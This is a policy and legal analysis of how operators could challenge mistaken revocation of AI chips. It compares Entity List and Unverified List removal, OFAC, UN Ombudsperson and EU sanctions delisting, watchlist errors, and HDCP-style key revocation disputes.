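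The best source on how long removal takes is Moloney (2025), *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, a law student's article on the Entity List. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company, spent four years on the list before its removal in 2024, and three other companies spent about three years each. Moloney treats these cases as evidence that the committee takes years longer than its 30-day deadline. They don't quite establish that, because the years are counted from the listing and the article doesn't say when any company requested removal, so a company might have waited three years before asking.

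Atempo got off the list much faster, in a little over 11 months. FEOC Platform, a database of restricted companies, dates Atempo's listing to 12 September 2025, and the removal took effect on 21 August 2026. BIS did not publish the information that persuaded the committee to remove the company. Moloney found that BIS often withholds its reasons for removals, which leaves later applicants with little to learn from.

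Moloney proposes modest remedies. The committee would have 60 days for each review, a deadline it might actually meet, along with more money and staff, and it would publish fuller reasons. A Commerce directory listed only three people working on the committee, although officials across the member agencies contribute to its decisions. More staff would shorten the queue, but a single veto could still block a removal, and Moloney does not propose changing that.

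A company can also come off the list without asking. The committee is supposed to review all entries every year, and any member agency can propose a removal at any time. But the company can't start either process, and it may never find out that one has taken place.

### The Unverified List

BIS can put a foreign company it has been unable to check on the Unverified List, which is milder than the Entity List. This can happen if BIS could not complete an inspection of how the company uses American goods, for reasons outside the US government's control, or if the company could not produce the goods or adequate records of them. BIS may use the Unverified List when it lacks the evidence for the Entity List, according to *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An Unverified listing does not by itself impose a licence requirement, but exporters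 must file extra paperwork for shipments to the company.

This fits a silent chip much better than the Entity List does. In the earlier case of GPUs stored in a warehouse until a new data centre gets power, BIS would only have to record that nobody had seen the GPUs, rather than predict whether the company was going to smuggle anything. The company would also know exactly what evidence was missing.

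Getting off the Unverified List is also simpler because Commerce alone reviews the request (PolicyRisk, *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests*, 2026), so no other department can veto it. In April 2025 BIS removed four companies after verifying that they were legitimate (PolicyRisk, *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*). A fifth company came off only because BIS had already moved it to the Entity List.

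WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes drugs under contract, is probably the closest case to a chip whose location nobody can confirm. Commerce put two of its subsidiaries on the Unverified List in February 2022. The company said pandemic restrictions had kept American inspectors from making their usual visits. Inspectors later completed the checks, and Commerce removed one subsidiary in October and the other in December. The company only had to show the inspectors its equipment, not prove that it had never diverted anything. Even so, it waited eight to ten months for visits it could not schedule itself.

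An honest company can also get stuck if its own government keeps inspectors out. In 2008, BIS made preventing an inspection a ground for adding a company to the Entity List, but required some link between the company's conduct and the failed inspection. In October 2022, BIS added that a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate could also lead to an Entity listing. A company could therefore move, without having done anything itself, from the list it can leave after one successful inspection to the Entity List, which it can leave only by a unanimous vote.

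### Going to court

A company that the committee turns down can still sue. In most disputes with a federal agency, it could rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's work under it from that kind of review, as Midpage's case summary *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd* explains. The June text of the Chip Security Act applies the section containing this exemption, section 1762, to its own chip rules, so an operator challenging a Commerce decision under those rules would probably face the same obstacle.

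The US Commerce Department listed Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in July 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the finding and petitioned for removal. Its parent group said it had been unable to reach a resolution with Commerce, according to Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action*, and the two companies sued in July 2021. They argued that the statute did not allow listings for human-rights reasons and that Commerce had no "specific and articulable facts" against the mill, according to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021).

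The companies sought a preliminary injunction, which would have taken the mill off the list while the case continued. They argued that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, which is much harder to show than that its evidence was weak. The district court thought they were unlikely to succeed and refused the injunction. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), two years after the listing. The companies also claimed in the lawsuit that the listing violated the constitutional right to due process, but they had not based their injunction request on that claim, so the appeal did not decide it.

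Companies have had more success challenging the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, where ordinary judicial review is available. The Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of that list in January 2021. A judge granted Xiaomi a preliminary injunction in March, finding the government's evidence thin, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the company in May.

Later challengers have been less successful. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, lost in the district court in July 2025. The drone maker DJI lost in the same court that September, but won part of its appeal on 14 August 2026 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (opinion by Judge Garcia, 2026). An operator with revoked chips might raise several of the arguments made in that case.

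DJI first argued that the Pentagon had violated due process by listing it without advance notice. The court held that DJI had no protected interest, because the listing had not largely shut it out of its business. DJI still led the world drone market, and one witness before a congressional commission put its share of consumer drones at 90%. The court contrasted DJI with a dairy company that did nearly all its business with the government and was effectively put out of business by an official finding that it "lacked integrity". A cloud company whose customers refuse all of its GPUs looks more like the dairy than like DJI. But it is doubtful whether a Malaysian company with no presence in the United States could invoke the American Constitution at all.

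DJI also disputed the evidence that it received help from Chinese military planners. The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that DJI had an official status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI argued that the article did not show it had received them. The court accepted the Pentagon's inference because the law requires only evidence that a reasonable person might find adequate. A court could easily uphold an inference drawn from an inaccurate location reading under that standard.

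The Pentagon had also found that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but DJI won its challenge to that finding because the Pentagon had blacked out every word of its explanation except the heading. The district court had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia wrote that a court can't do that because it must judge an agency's decision by the agency's own reasons. The appeals court sent the question back to the district court, which may now read the classified explanation in private and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

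The victory did not get DJI off the list. In June 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Pentagon published a new annual list that included DJI for several new reasons, among them an award from the Chinese government. A company that challenges one year's reasons may therefore be listed again for different ones. Because DJI won under ordinary administrative law, a company on the Entity List probably couldn't use the same argument against the Commerce Department.

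### Chips that are already running

The Entity List restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A listing doesn't require a company to switch off equipment it already lawfully owns. Megaspeed can't easily buy more Nvidia chips, but a listed company can keep renting out the ones it has. Revocation could cut off the income from those chips too.

An operator accused of diversion could have its chips revoked and also be put on the Entity List. Under the chip rules that Commerce issued in November 2026, foreign companies involved in evasion could be added to the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The operator might then have to persuade the committee to remove it from the list and whoever revoked the chips to reinstate them. Even if an inspection cleared the chips, the company might stay on the list.

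The slow removal procedure would also do far more damage to an operator whose chips had been revoked than to one that was only listed. Suppose the Malaysian company spends three years on the Entity List, about as long as three of Moloney's examples did. Some of its GPUs would break down in that time, and it might be unable to replace them. Being unable to expand would probably hurt more, but the company could survive. If all 1,000 GPUs were instead out of service for those three years, at the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the company would lose about $53 million in revenue, probably more than it paid for the chips.

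## What do sanctions delisting procedures show about correcting mistakes?

Revoking a chip is more like freezing a bank account than adding a company to the Entity List, because financial sanctions take away the use of things a person already owns, while the Entity List mainly limits what a company can buy. Financial sanctions usually take effect overnight and without a hearing. Governments have imposed them for decades on suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and their business partners, and sometimes on the wrong people. The United States, the United Nations and the European Union handle complaints about mistaken sanctions differently.

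| | US Treasury | UN Ombudsperson | EU courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The office that imposed the sanctions | An independent reviewer, whom a committee can overrule | Judges |
| Who sees the evidence | The office; the listed party can get an edited summary | The reviewer, if governments share it | The judges and, as a rule, the listed party |
| How long it takes | No deadline | Roughly 9 to 13 months | Often years |
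| If nobody acts | The listing stays | The listing ends, once the reviewer has recommended it | The listing stays, though many EU lists expire unless renewed |

### Asking the Treasury to think again

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list. Once OFAC lists someone, Americans must freeze any of that person's property they hold and may not deal in it. The listed person can petition for removal under a regulation, 31 CFR 501.807, which the Treasury last revised in the Federal Register (2024). The petitioner can argue that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing, or that circumstances have changed since. OFAC must send a written decision, but the regulation sets no deadline, and OFAC may refuse to meet the petitioner before it finishes its review.

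In June 2026 OFAC opened an online portal for delisting petitions. Global Sanctions' guide *US De-listing* reports that OFAC aims to check within 7 to 10 business days whether a petition is complete, and typically sends a first questionnaire within 90 days of opening the case. OFAC has no target time for the full reinvestigation that follows. A listed person can also use the portal to request a "courtesy document", an unclassified and redacted summary of the evidence. Anyone OFAC turns down can petition again as often as they like, but will probably be turned down again without new arguments or evidence.

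According to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide*, a claim that the listing had an insufficient basis "requires evidence in existence prior to the imposition of sanctions". Applied literally to chips, this rule would exclude an inspection that found all 1,000 of the Malaysian company's GPUs a week after their revocation, even though that would be the best evidence the company could have. The company would have to rely on older logs and invoices, or claim a change in circumstances, which would amount to conceding that the revocation was right at the time. A procedure for chips should accept later inspections, since a GPU found in its rack is good evidence that nobody shipped it to China the month before.

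The Treasury doesn't appear to publish how many petitions it receives, how many it grants or how long they take. Information about delays comes from lawsuits, which probably overrepresent slow cases. According to a case summary by law.co, OFAC took 17 months, from October 2022 to March 2024, to refuse a petition from a man named Nabizada, whom it accused of helping Iran's Quds Force sell oil. But in 2016 it refused a Panamanian family's request within weeks, because they had offered no evidence against the listing.

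The worst documented delay was in the case of Fernando Zevallos, the founder of a Peruvian airline, whom President George W. Bush designated a drug trafficker in June 2004. Zevallos petitioned that December and sued the following year, then dropped the lawsuit. OFAC assumed he had also withdrawn the petition but didn't tell him, and at some point it lost his exhibits. He tried again in 2009, answered a questionnaire and wrote three times to ask for a decision. OFAC refused his request in 2013, three months after he sued a second time.

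In *Zevallos v. Obama*, Judge Griffith (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld OFAC's refusal to delist Zevallos. He wrote that losing the exhibits was a serious but harmless error, because OFAC had assumed that everything Zevallos said about them was true. The delay was legally harmless too, because an earlier decision would also have been a refusal. Zevallos was by then serving a 20-year sentence in Peru, so few readers will feel that the court failed an innocent man, but the same test applies to everyone. A court asks whether the evidence could support OFAC's decision, even if it could equally support the petitioner's account, and newspaper articles can be enough. The D.C. Circuit (2020) applied the same standard to Ayman Joumaa, an alleged money launderer who had also petitioned and lost.

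### Being told why

A petitioner can't rebut an accusation without knowing what it is. In February 2004, OFAC froze the assets of a charity, the Oregon branch of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation. OFAC gave no reasons and asked for a copy of the Koran, so the charity had to guess what it was suspected of. It correctly guessed that a $150,000 donation for Chechnya was a problem, but it also wrongly guessed that OFAC objected to its distribution of Korans. After seven months, OFAC issued a press release that gave only one of the three reasons it eventually relied on.

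In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this violated due process. The judges required a timely statement of reasons unless national security prevents one. Without it, they wrote, "even simple factual errors may go uncorrected". They cited a similar ruling about KindHearts, an Ohio charity that had waited about 34 months for an explanation. OFAC objected that giving reasons to everyone on its lists would overwhelm it. The court was unconvinced, partly because very few listed people seemed to respond to OFAC.

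The court found enough evidence for two of the three reasons for listing Al Haramain and let the listing stand despite the violation, according to the part of the opinion reproduced by Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The court also accepted that many foreigners on the list probably can't claim due process, so the chip rules themselves would need to guarantee a foreign chip operator an explanation.

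### Clerical errors and negotiated removals

OFAC has a separate procedure for property frozen because of mistaken identity or a typing error. A GPU revoked because two digits were reversed would be a similar case. Since August 2024, though, only the party that froze the property can use this procedure. If a bank freezes the wrong customer's account, the bank may ask OFAC for permission to release the money, but the customer has to apply for a licence through another division. The equivalent for chips would be a quick correction that only Nvidia, not the GPU's owner, could request. This restriction makes some sense when the bank spots its own mistake, but it works badly if the bank, or Nvidia, has no particular reason to look for one.

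Large companies can negotiate their removal from a sanctions list. OFAC sanctioned the Russian aluminium producer Rusal, its parent En+ and a related power company in April 2018 because of their links to the billionaire Oleg Deripaska. That December, the U.S. Treasury (2018) told Congress it would lift the sanctions, after the companies agreed to restructure. Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall from 70% to 44.95%, and Americans or Britons would fill half the seats on a new 12-member board, according to the law firm Wiley's *OFAC Announces Intent to Terminate Sanctions on En+ Group, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo*. OFAC's *Terms of Removal Agreement* made the removal conditional on the companies' compliance and required their officers to certify the companies' reports. Members of both houses of Congress protested that Deripaska's concessions were inadequate but failed to stop the removal, according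 to FreightWaves' *Formerly sanctioned Russian firms now delisted*. OFAC took the companies off the list on 27 January 2019.

OFAC never suggested that listing Rusal had been a mistake, so the agreement is a better model for the company that actually lost 50 of its 1,000 GPUs. An authority could restore the other 950 if the company dismissed whoever was responsible and accepted regular audits for a few years. An innocent company might accept similar terms just to get its chips back, and then have to pay for audits because of somebody else's error.

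The aluminium market needed Rusal, so while the company negotiated, OFAC issued general licences, which are permissions open to anyone, to let some business with the companies continue. The Panamanian family sought similar relief by offering to place its assets in trusts under independent managers approved by the US government. OFAC refused because the proposed terms left the family with some control. An independent manager might be easier to arrange for a data centre, where the authority mostly wants to be sure that nobody moves the hardware.

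### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups associated with Islamic State and al-Qaida, and every UN member must freeze their funds. A committee of the Council's 15 members runs the list and decides by consensus, so until 2011 any one member could keep a name on it, just as any one agency can keep a company on the Entity List.

The Council had created the office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 to hear petitions from people on this list. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, then two months questioning the petitioner and relaying the answers to the committee's members. Either stage can run two months longer. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report that recommends keeping or removing the name. Under rules the Council adopted in 2011, the name stays on the list if the report recommends keeping it. If the report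 recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Security Council.

The consensus rule remains, but it now favours the petitioner. In the earlier example, four agencies each had an 80% chance of accepting an innocent company's evidence, and the company succeeded about 41% of the time because all four had to agree. If the removal goes ahead unless all four object, it fails only when all four reject the evidence, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With the same agencies and the same evidence, the company now succeeds 99.8% of the time, subject to the earlier caveats about this example. The rule would also help a guilty company that had fooled the reviewer, so the result depends almost entirely on how good the reviewer is.

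By early 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had completed 106 cases, 103 of them with a full report. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *26th biannual report to SC* explains that in the other three, the committee removed the petitioners from the list before the Ombudsperson had reported. The office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024, with no new ones since its previous report. Roughly two thirds of the completed cases seem to have ended in removal. Removal doesn't show that the original listing was a mistake, because the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so a petitioner who belonged to al-Qaida and then left can also succeed.

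The committee was still removing people this way in June 2025, according to a UN notice that Bahamas Customs republished. But the procedure covers only this one list, and it depends heavily on one person. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had three cases pending when the Ombudsperson left in December 2021, and it submitted two of the reports early so that they would be on file by then.

### Kadi, and who has to prove what

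The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its al-Qaida list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his funds as a result. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because nobody had told Kadi the reasons for it or given him a chance to answer them. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

The European Commission used the three months to relist him. It obtained a summary of reasons from the UN, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply, and adopted a new regulation. Kadi sued again, and the EU's General Court annulled the new listing in September 2010. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) rejected the final appeals in a judgment known as *Kadi II*.

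Carter-Ruck's *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing*, a note by the law firm that represented Kadi, explains that by then the UN's summary satisfied the duty to give reasons, but no evidence supported the allegations in it. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) describes how the judges considered each allegation alongside Kadi's answer and found none of them substantiated. The Commission had no evidence to produce because the UN had given it only the summary.

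The authorities had to prove their reasons for listing Kadi, and he didn't have to disprove them, although one well-supported reason would have been enough to keep him on the list. An American court would probably have asked only whether the file could support the decision. The difference would matter most to an operator whose records are incomplete through no fault of its own. If a reseller went bankrupt and its delivery receipts disappeared, the operator couldn't disprove an allegation about a delivery, but the authority might not be able to prove it either.

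*Kadi II* is also relevant to a revocation that Nvidia carried out on the Commerce Department's instructions. Nvidia might have only a list of serial numbers and a sentence about diversion, much as the Commission had only the summary. Anyone hearing an appeal would need the evidence from Commerce, and would never get it through a procedure that made Nvidia the only party to the dispute.

Kadi won in court in 2010, but his money stayed frozen because, under EU rules, an annulled regulation generally stays in force until any appeal is over. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012 after a petition to the Ombudsperson, and the EU followed within days. By then he had been unable to use his European assets for 11 years. Carter-Ruck considers that the EU never validly listed him.

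### The form with the wrong boxes ticked

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford. The form listed six watchlists, and he was supposed to tick the ones she should *not* go on. He instead ticked the four he wanted her on, which kept her off those four and put her on the other two, including the no-fly list.

Police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and held her for about two hours. Officials let her fly the next day, but in March, after she had gone home, an airline in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight back to Stanford. She submitted the official form for people who believe they are on a watchlist by mistake. Almost a year later, officials replied that they had modified any records they had found to need correction. They did not tell her whether they had corrected anything or whether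 she was on a list.

Ibrahim sued in January 2006. Two weeks later, an official asked for her removal from every watchlist because the FBI had closed its case and found no link to terrorism. Over the next few years the government removed her from its central terrorism database, restored her, removed her again, and then restored her under a secret exception to its own standard. The Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019) describes how the government fought her requests for evidence throughout. The government admitted in May 2013 that her no-fly listing had been inadvertent. The agent who made the mistake learned of it that September, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

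The trial judge, William Alsup, ordered the government in January 2014 to trace the error through every database that might have received it, correct each one, and certify under oath that it had done so. Other agencies had copied the entry into their own records, so correcting the central database was not enough. Similarly, Nvidia might restore a wrongly revoked chip's certificate while a cloud marketplace, an insurer or a foreign customs service kept using an old list of diverted chips.

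The mistaken form explains only part of what happened to Ibrahim. The government refused her visas in 2009 and 2013 because of other, classified information, even though it conceded at trial that she had never been a threat. But for more than eight years, nobody seems to have asked the agent whether he had meant to put her on the no-fly list. Somebody had to ask him to discover the error, because the form did nominate her and checking the paperwork wouldn't have revealed that he hadn't meant it to.

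The government could also act quickly. On the first day of the trial, Ibrahim's daughter, an American citizen due to testify, reported that she could not board her flight because of an entry in the same database. The judge told the lawyers to investigate, and officials updated her record that day.

### Secret evidence

Officials often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. In *Fares v. Smith*, Judge Pillard (2018) considered the case of the Panamanian family, who ran duty-free shops and were accused of laundering drug money. They asked OFAC for the evidence, and it sent them a file that was almost entirely blacked out. The government's lawyers argued that revealing more would expose informants and the targets of current investigations, and could get people killed. In the *Zevallos* case, Griffith added that foreign governments may be unwilling to hand over their records and that diplomacy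 can limit what American officials say in public. Even Alsup, who called the government's treatment of Ibrahim "Kafkaesque", agreed that warning people before listing them would help terrorists.

Some of these reasons for secrecy also apply to chips. If only three people at a reseller knew about a shipment, its date alone might identify the informant. A smuggler who knew which landmarks an authority used, and how slow a reply it would tolerate, could plan around them. Advance warning of a revocation would give a smuggler time to sell the GPUs to an unsuspecting buyer, but that reason no longer applies once the authority has revoked the chips.

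The most common compromise is an unclassified summary. OFAC gave the Panamanian family two paragraphs the day after they sued, and several pages two months later. The longer version named specific airport shops, property developments and a bank, but gave no sources. Pillard thought that OFAC would have to remove the family if they could rebut every specific allegation. They had already submitted an independent audit of some of the shops' transactions. They lost because they demanded all the evidence or immediate removal, and didn't ask the court to examine the blacked-out material or to let a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

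A cleared lawyer can test the evidence but can't tell the client what is in it. This would be a severe handicap in a location dispute, because the lawyer couldn't ask the company's network engineer whether a cable had failed on a given night. A cleared engineer would probably be more useful than a cleared lawyer, and ideally the company would have both. Courts don't always require either. In *Opinion and Order* (2016), a federal court in Oregon considered complaints from people on the no-fly list that the government's revised appeal procedure had offered them neither cleared counsel nor proper summaries. The Ninth Circuit upheld that procedure in 2019.

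A judge or independent reviewer could also read the secret material alone. This should catch an empty file, such as the Commission's file on Kadi, but is less likely to catch a plausible false statement. Alsup read the classified information behind Ibrahim's visa refusals and concluded that it justified them "if accurate", but he could not check its accuracy by asking her. The Ombudsperson can question the petitioner as well as read the file, which is an improvement. However, the Ombudsperson depends on governments choosing to share what they know.

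The EU's solution is the strictest. Its courts disregard any allegation if the authorities won't show them the evidence for it. An authority with a genuine secret may then have to choose between protecting its source and keeping the sanction.

### What an operator would need to know

Chip-location disputes should need less secrecy than terrorism cases because the accusation is narrower. Pillard quotes an older ruling that a good summary gives the "who", "what", "when" and "where" of the allegations. For a GPU, the authority could write that at 02:14 on 3 March, a device using a certain certificate answered a server in Hong Kong in 1.2 milliseconds. This would place the device within 120 km of the server and well over 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur. The notice wouldn't have to reveal the server's address or whether a tip had prompted the test.

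The operator could use that sentence to look for a record of the same GPU attesting to a customer in Malaysia at 02:14, which would suggest that two devices shared an identity. It could also ask for a test from another landmark, in case the authority had registered the first landmark's location incorrectly. It could do neither if the notice only accused it of diversion. If the evidence was a tip, the authority might have to withhold more, but it could still name the GPUs it believed were missing, and the operator could produce them.

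An Ombudsperson for chips shouldn't need nine months, because a reviewer can send somebody to look at a GPU. At the $48,000 a day assumed earlier, nine months would cost the Malaysian company about $13 million. Even the ten business days OFAC takes to check that a petition is complete would cost the company $672,000. An inspection could take a week or so, and the chips could return to service a fixed number of days later unless the authority gave reasons for objecting.

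If that clock started as soon as an operator filed a petition, a smuggler could file thousands and wait for an understaffed Commerce Department to miss its deadlines. At the UN, the clock starts only after the Ombudsperson has investigated and recommended removal. For chips, the equivalent starting point would be an inspector's report that the GPUs are where they should be.

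## How do existing systems handle disputes over revoked device keys and certificates?

Film studios and electronics companies license HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which relies on keys in televisions and video players. Under the licence, a manufacturer can object before anyone revokes a key, and the key normally keeps working until an arbitrator or a court has ruled. This reverses the order used for sanctions, which take effect before they are disputed.

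HDCP is probably the closest private precedent for revoking AI chips. It encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen, so that people can't copy films from the cable. The company Digital Content Protection issues the secret keys and licenses manufacturers to put them in their products. Each set of keys has a public identifying number. To revoke a set, the company adds its number to a list that goes out with films, and players that have received the list refuse to send protected video to any screen using those keys. The screen still shows everything else, much as a GPU with a revoked certificate still computes.

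### Objecting before the revocation

Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows the company to revoke keys on only three grounds: a set of keys has been cloned and appears in more than one device; the keys have been made public, lost, stolen or "otherwise misdirected"; or the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent government authority requires the revocation. The company can't revoke keys merely because a manufacturer broke the contract or built a bad product.

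Diversion is not one of the listed grounds for revocation. If a smuggler takes a GPU to China with its key intact, nobody has copied or leaked the key, and "otherwise misdirected" seems to refer to stray keys rather than devices sold in the wrong country. A similar agreement for chips would have to add diversion as a ground. Diversion would also be harder to prove than cloning, because it depends on what the export authorisation allowed as well as where the chip is.

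Digital Content Protection must give the manufacturer at least 15 business days' notice of a revocation and state the grounds. A manufacturer that disagrees responds with a sworn statement of facts that contradict those grounds. Digital Content Protection then has 15 days to drop the revocation, if the studios that requested it agree, or to declare a dispute. Either side has another 30 days to start an arbitration, although a studio needs two others to join it. Other studios and affected manufacturers get 20 business days to decide whether to take part, and the arbitrator tries to rule within a month after that.

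This would take about four months if everyone used all the time allowed, and about two if everyone hurried. The keys work throughout, so the manufacturer has little reason to rush. It doesn't have to start the arbitration either, because an objection blocks the revocation until somebody else gets a ruling. By contrast, delay hurts an operator trying to get off the Entity List, because it stays restricted until somebody acts.

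The licence's procedural appendix requires whoever wants the revocation to prove the grounds by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not to be true. The main text is slightly less demanding. It lets the company go ahead with the revocation once an arbitrator finds that the accuser has shown a "likelihood of success". The two standards could give different results in a close case. Under either one, a manufacturer with poor records could win because the accuser's evidence was weak, as Kadi did in the European courts.

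The arbitrator must give written reasons, but the proceedings are confidential. No dispute under this procedure appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has used it or whether its deadlines are met.

The HDCP procedure protects manufacturers much less when a government demands the revocation. The arbitrator may decide only whether one of the three grounds exists, and a government's demand is one of them. Suppose Nvidia had copied this procedure and the Commerce Department ordered it to revoke the Malaysian company's 1,000 GPUs. The arbitrator could check whether Commerce had issued the order, but not whether the location reading behind it was correct. Government orders are one of the likelier ways for a chip to lose its certificate, so an appeal procedure for chips would also have to let someone examine the government's evidence.

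### Urgent revocations and the 25-dollar remedy

The normal process can leave a stolen key in use for four months. If waiting would cause "substantial and imminent harm" to other manufacturers, the studios or the security of HDCP, Digital Content Protection or a studio can ask a court for an urgent ruling. The court applies the same test as for a preliminary injunction, which includes whether the accuser is likely to win. If the court agrees, Digital Content Protection can revoke the key with less notice, and the arbitration continues afterwards.

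This would suit chips fairly well. An authority with good evidence that a fleet was about to disappear could act within days, but would have to persuade a judge first. Weak evidence, such as a few slow replies to a ping, probably wouldn't be enough.

The remedy is much less generous if the urgent revocation turns out to be wrong. Digital Content Protection chooses between undoing the revocation and paying the manufacturer for each affected device. The payment is the device's market value or $25, whichever is less. So a manufacturer that has proved its keys were sound might get $25 per television while its keys stay revoked. Digital Content Protection's total liability also can't exceed the annual fee the manufacturer paid it over the previous year.

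For the 1,000 GPUs, $25 each would come to $25,000, or about half a day's rent at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, and the cap might reduce that. Manufacturers can owe far more under the licence, between $1 million and $8 million, if their products seriously break its security rules.

Read literally, the $25 remedy applies only when Digital Content Protection asked the court for the urgent ruling, so a manufacturer seems to get nothing if a studio asked for it.

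The licence has a separate remedy for revoking the wrong key, as in the earlier example of the GPU in São Paulo, where somebody reversed two digits. The company may have to compensate the manufacturer for direct losses, up to the key fees the manufacturer paid in the previous six months, but only if the company was reckless or grossly negligent, so the manufacturer would get nothing for an ordinary typing error.

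Even winning the arbitration can be expensive, because the two sides normally split its cost and pay their own lawyers. A side that proves its case by clear and convincing evidence can recover up to $1 million in costs, but the arbitrator cannot make Digital Content Protection pay the other side's lawyers.

All these rights belong to the manufacturer. Somebody whose television stops showing films can't object, join the arbitration or demand the $25, although the company may choose to pay the manufacturer's customers directly. This matters less for televisions, because a manufacturer with thousands of angry customers has a reason to fight for them. Nvidia might have much less reason to fight for one Malaysian cloud company, particularly if Nvidia itself revoked the GPUs. The most important change before using this procedure for chips would be to give the operator the same rights.

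### Other licences for televisions

DTCP (Digital Transmission Content Protection) does a similar job to HDCP for video sent between devices in the home. Its second version, DTCP2, gives manufacturers less certainty about notice. Shortening the notice period under HDCP requires a court order, but the DTCP2 licensing body can shorten it "in its sole discretion" if it thinks circumstances warrant it, according to Law Insider's *Notice of Revocation*, a clause from a collection of contracts.

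The same clause lets the DTCP2 body revoke a certificate without the manufacturer's consent on one ground, which appears to be the counterpart of HDCP's government order. This is at least clearer than HDCP's rules, which, read literally, would let a manufacturer's objection block a revocation that the government had demanded. In practice, Digital Content Protection would presumably obey the government.

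DTCP2 also excludes some revocations of "common" certificates, which many devices share, from its ordinary procedure (Law Insider, *Revocation Procedures*). Each GPU has its own certificate, so chips should not need this exception, but an authority that monitored chips in groups might be tempted to add one.

CI Plus, a system for pay-television modules, can de-register a whole type of device at once. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025) also provides for rescinding a de-registration. De-registering a whole GPU model would affect every honest owner, so it would be a poor response to smuggling by a few owners.

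Philips once proposed a copy-protection scheme with much stricter rules for accusers. Under its *OCPS term sheet*, anyone who alleged that a private key had leaked would have to produce the key, and anyone who alleged cloning would have to produce two devices with the same identity. A neutral arbitrator with enough technical knowledge would settle any dispute, and whoever asked for the revocation would have to indemnify Philips.

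This rule would have protected the company in the earlier example whose GPU seemed to be in Malaysia and China at once. The authority would have needed to obtain the second device, not just a reading from a server in Hong Kong. The rule is probably too strict for smuggling cases, since American inspectors can't seize a GPU from a data centre in Shenzhen. But it would be reasonable to expect the authority to hand over the signed reply it relied on, so that the operator could check which certificate had produced it. Making accusers liable for mistakes would also discourage careless tips, though probably some good ones too.

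### DigiCert and Alegeus

A certificate authority is a company that vouches that a particular key belongs to a particular website, and browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid certificate. For some kinds of mistake, rules agreed by certificate authorities and browser makers require the authority to revoke the certificate within 24 hours, even if the customer did nothing wrong.

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found that it had made such a mistake. Before issuing a certificate, it asks the customer to prove control of the website, for example by publishing a random value in the site's address records. In one version of this test the value had to begin with an underscore, and DigiCert had left the underscore out. The underscore matters because some services let strangers create ordinary subdomains, which can't begin with one. Without it, a stranger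 might in principle pass the test for somebody else's site.

The mistake affected 83,267 certificates. On 29 July, DigiCert told customers that it would revoke the certificates within 24 hours. Many customers didn't see the message in time, and some took it for a phishing attempt, according to *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's incident report on a public forum run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The American cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that the revocations might disrupt websites, services and applications.

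Alegeus Technologies, a DigiCert customer, runs websites where Americans manage their health benefits. On 30 July it sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract, heise online's *DigiCert* (2024) reported, and asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that keeps things as they are until a hearing. About an hour later, without having heard from DigiCert, the court barred the company from revoking the certificates for 72 Alegeus websites for up to seven days.

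*Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making body, summarises Alegeus's case. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose it to penalties and lawsuits. It also argued that DigiCert had promised valid certificates and had caused the problem itself, and that a week's delay would do DigiCert no harm. According to the slides, however, the court did not see all the contract documents, and the industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation. DigiCert later said that its main contract with Alegeus incorporated those terms by reference. No judge ruled on the point, because DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates and the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the restraining order, which it did on 3 August.

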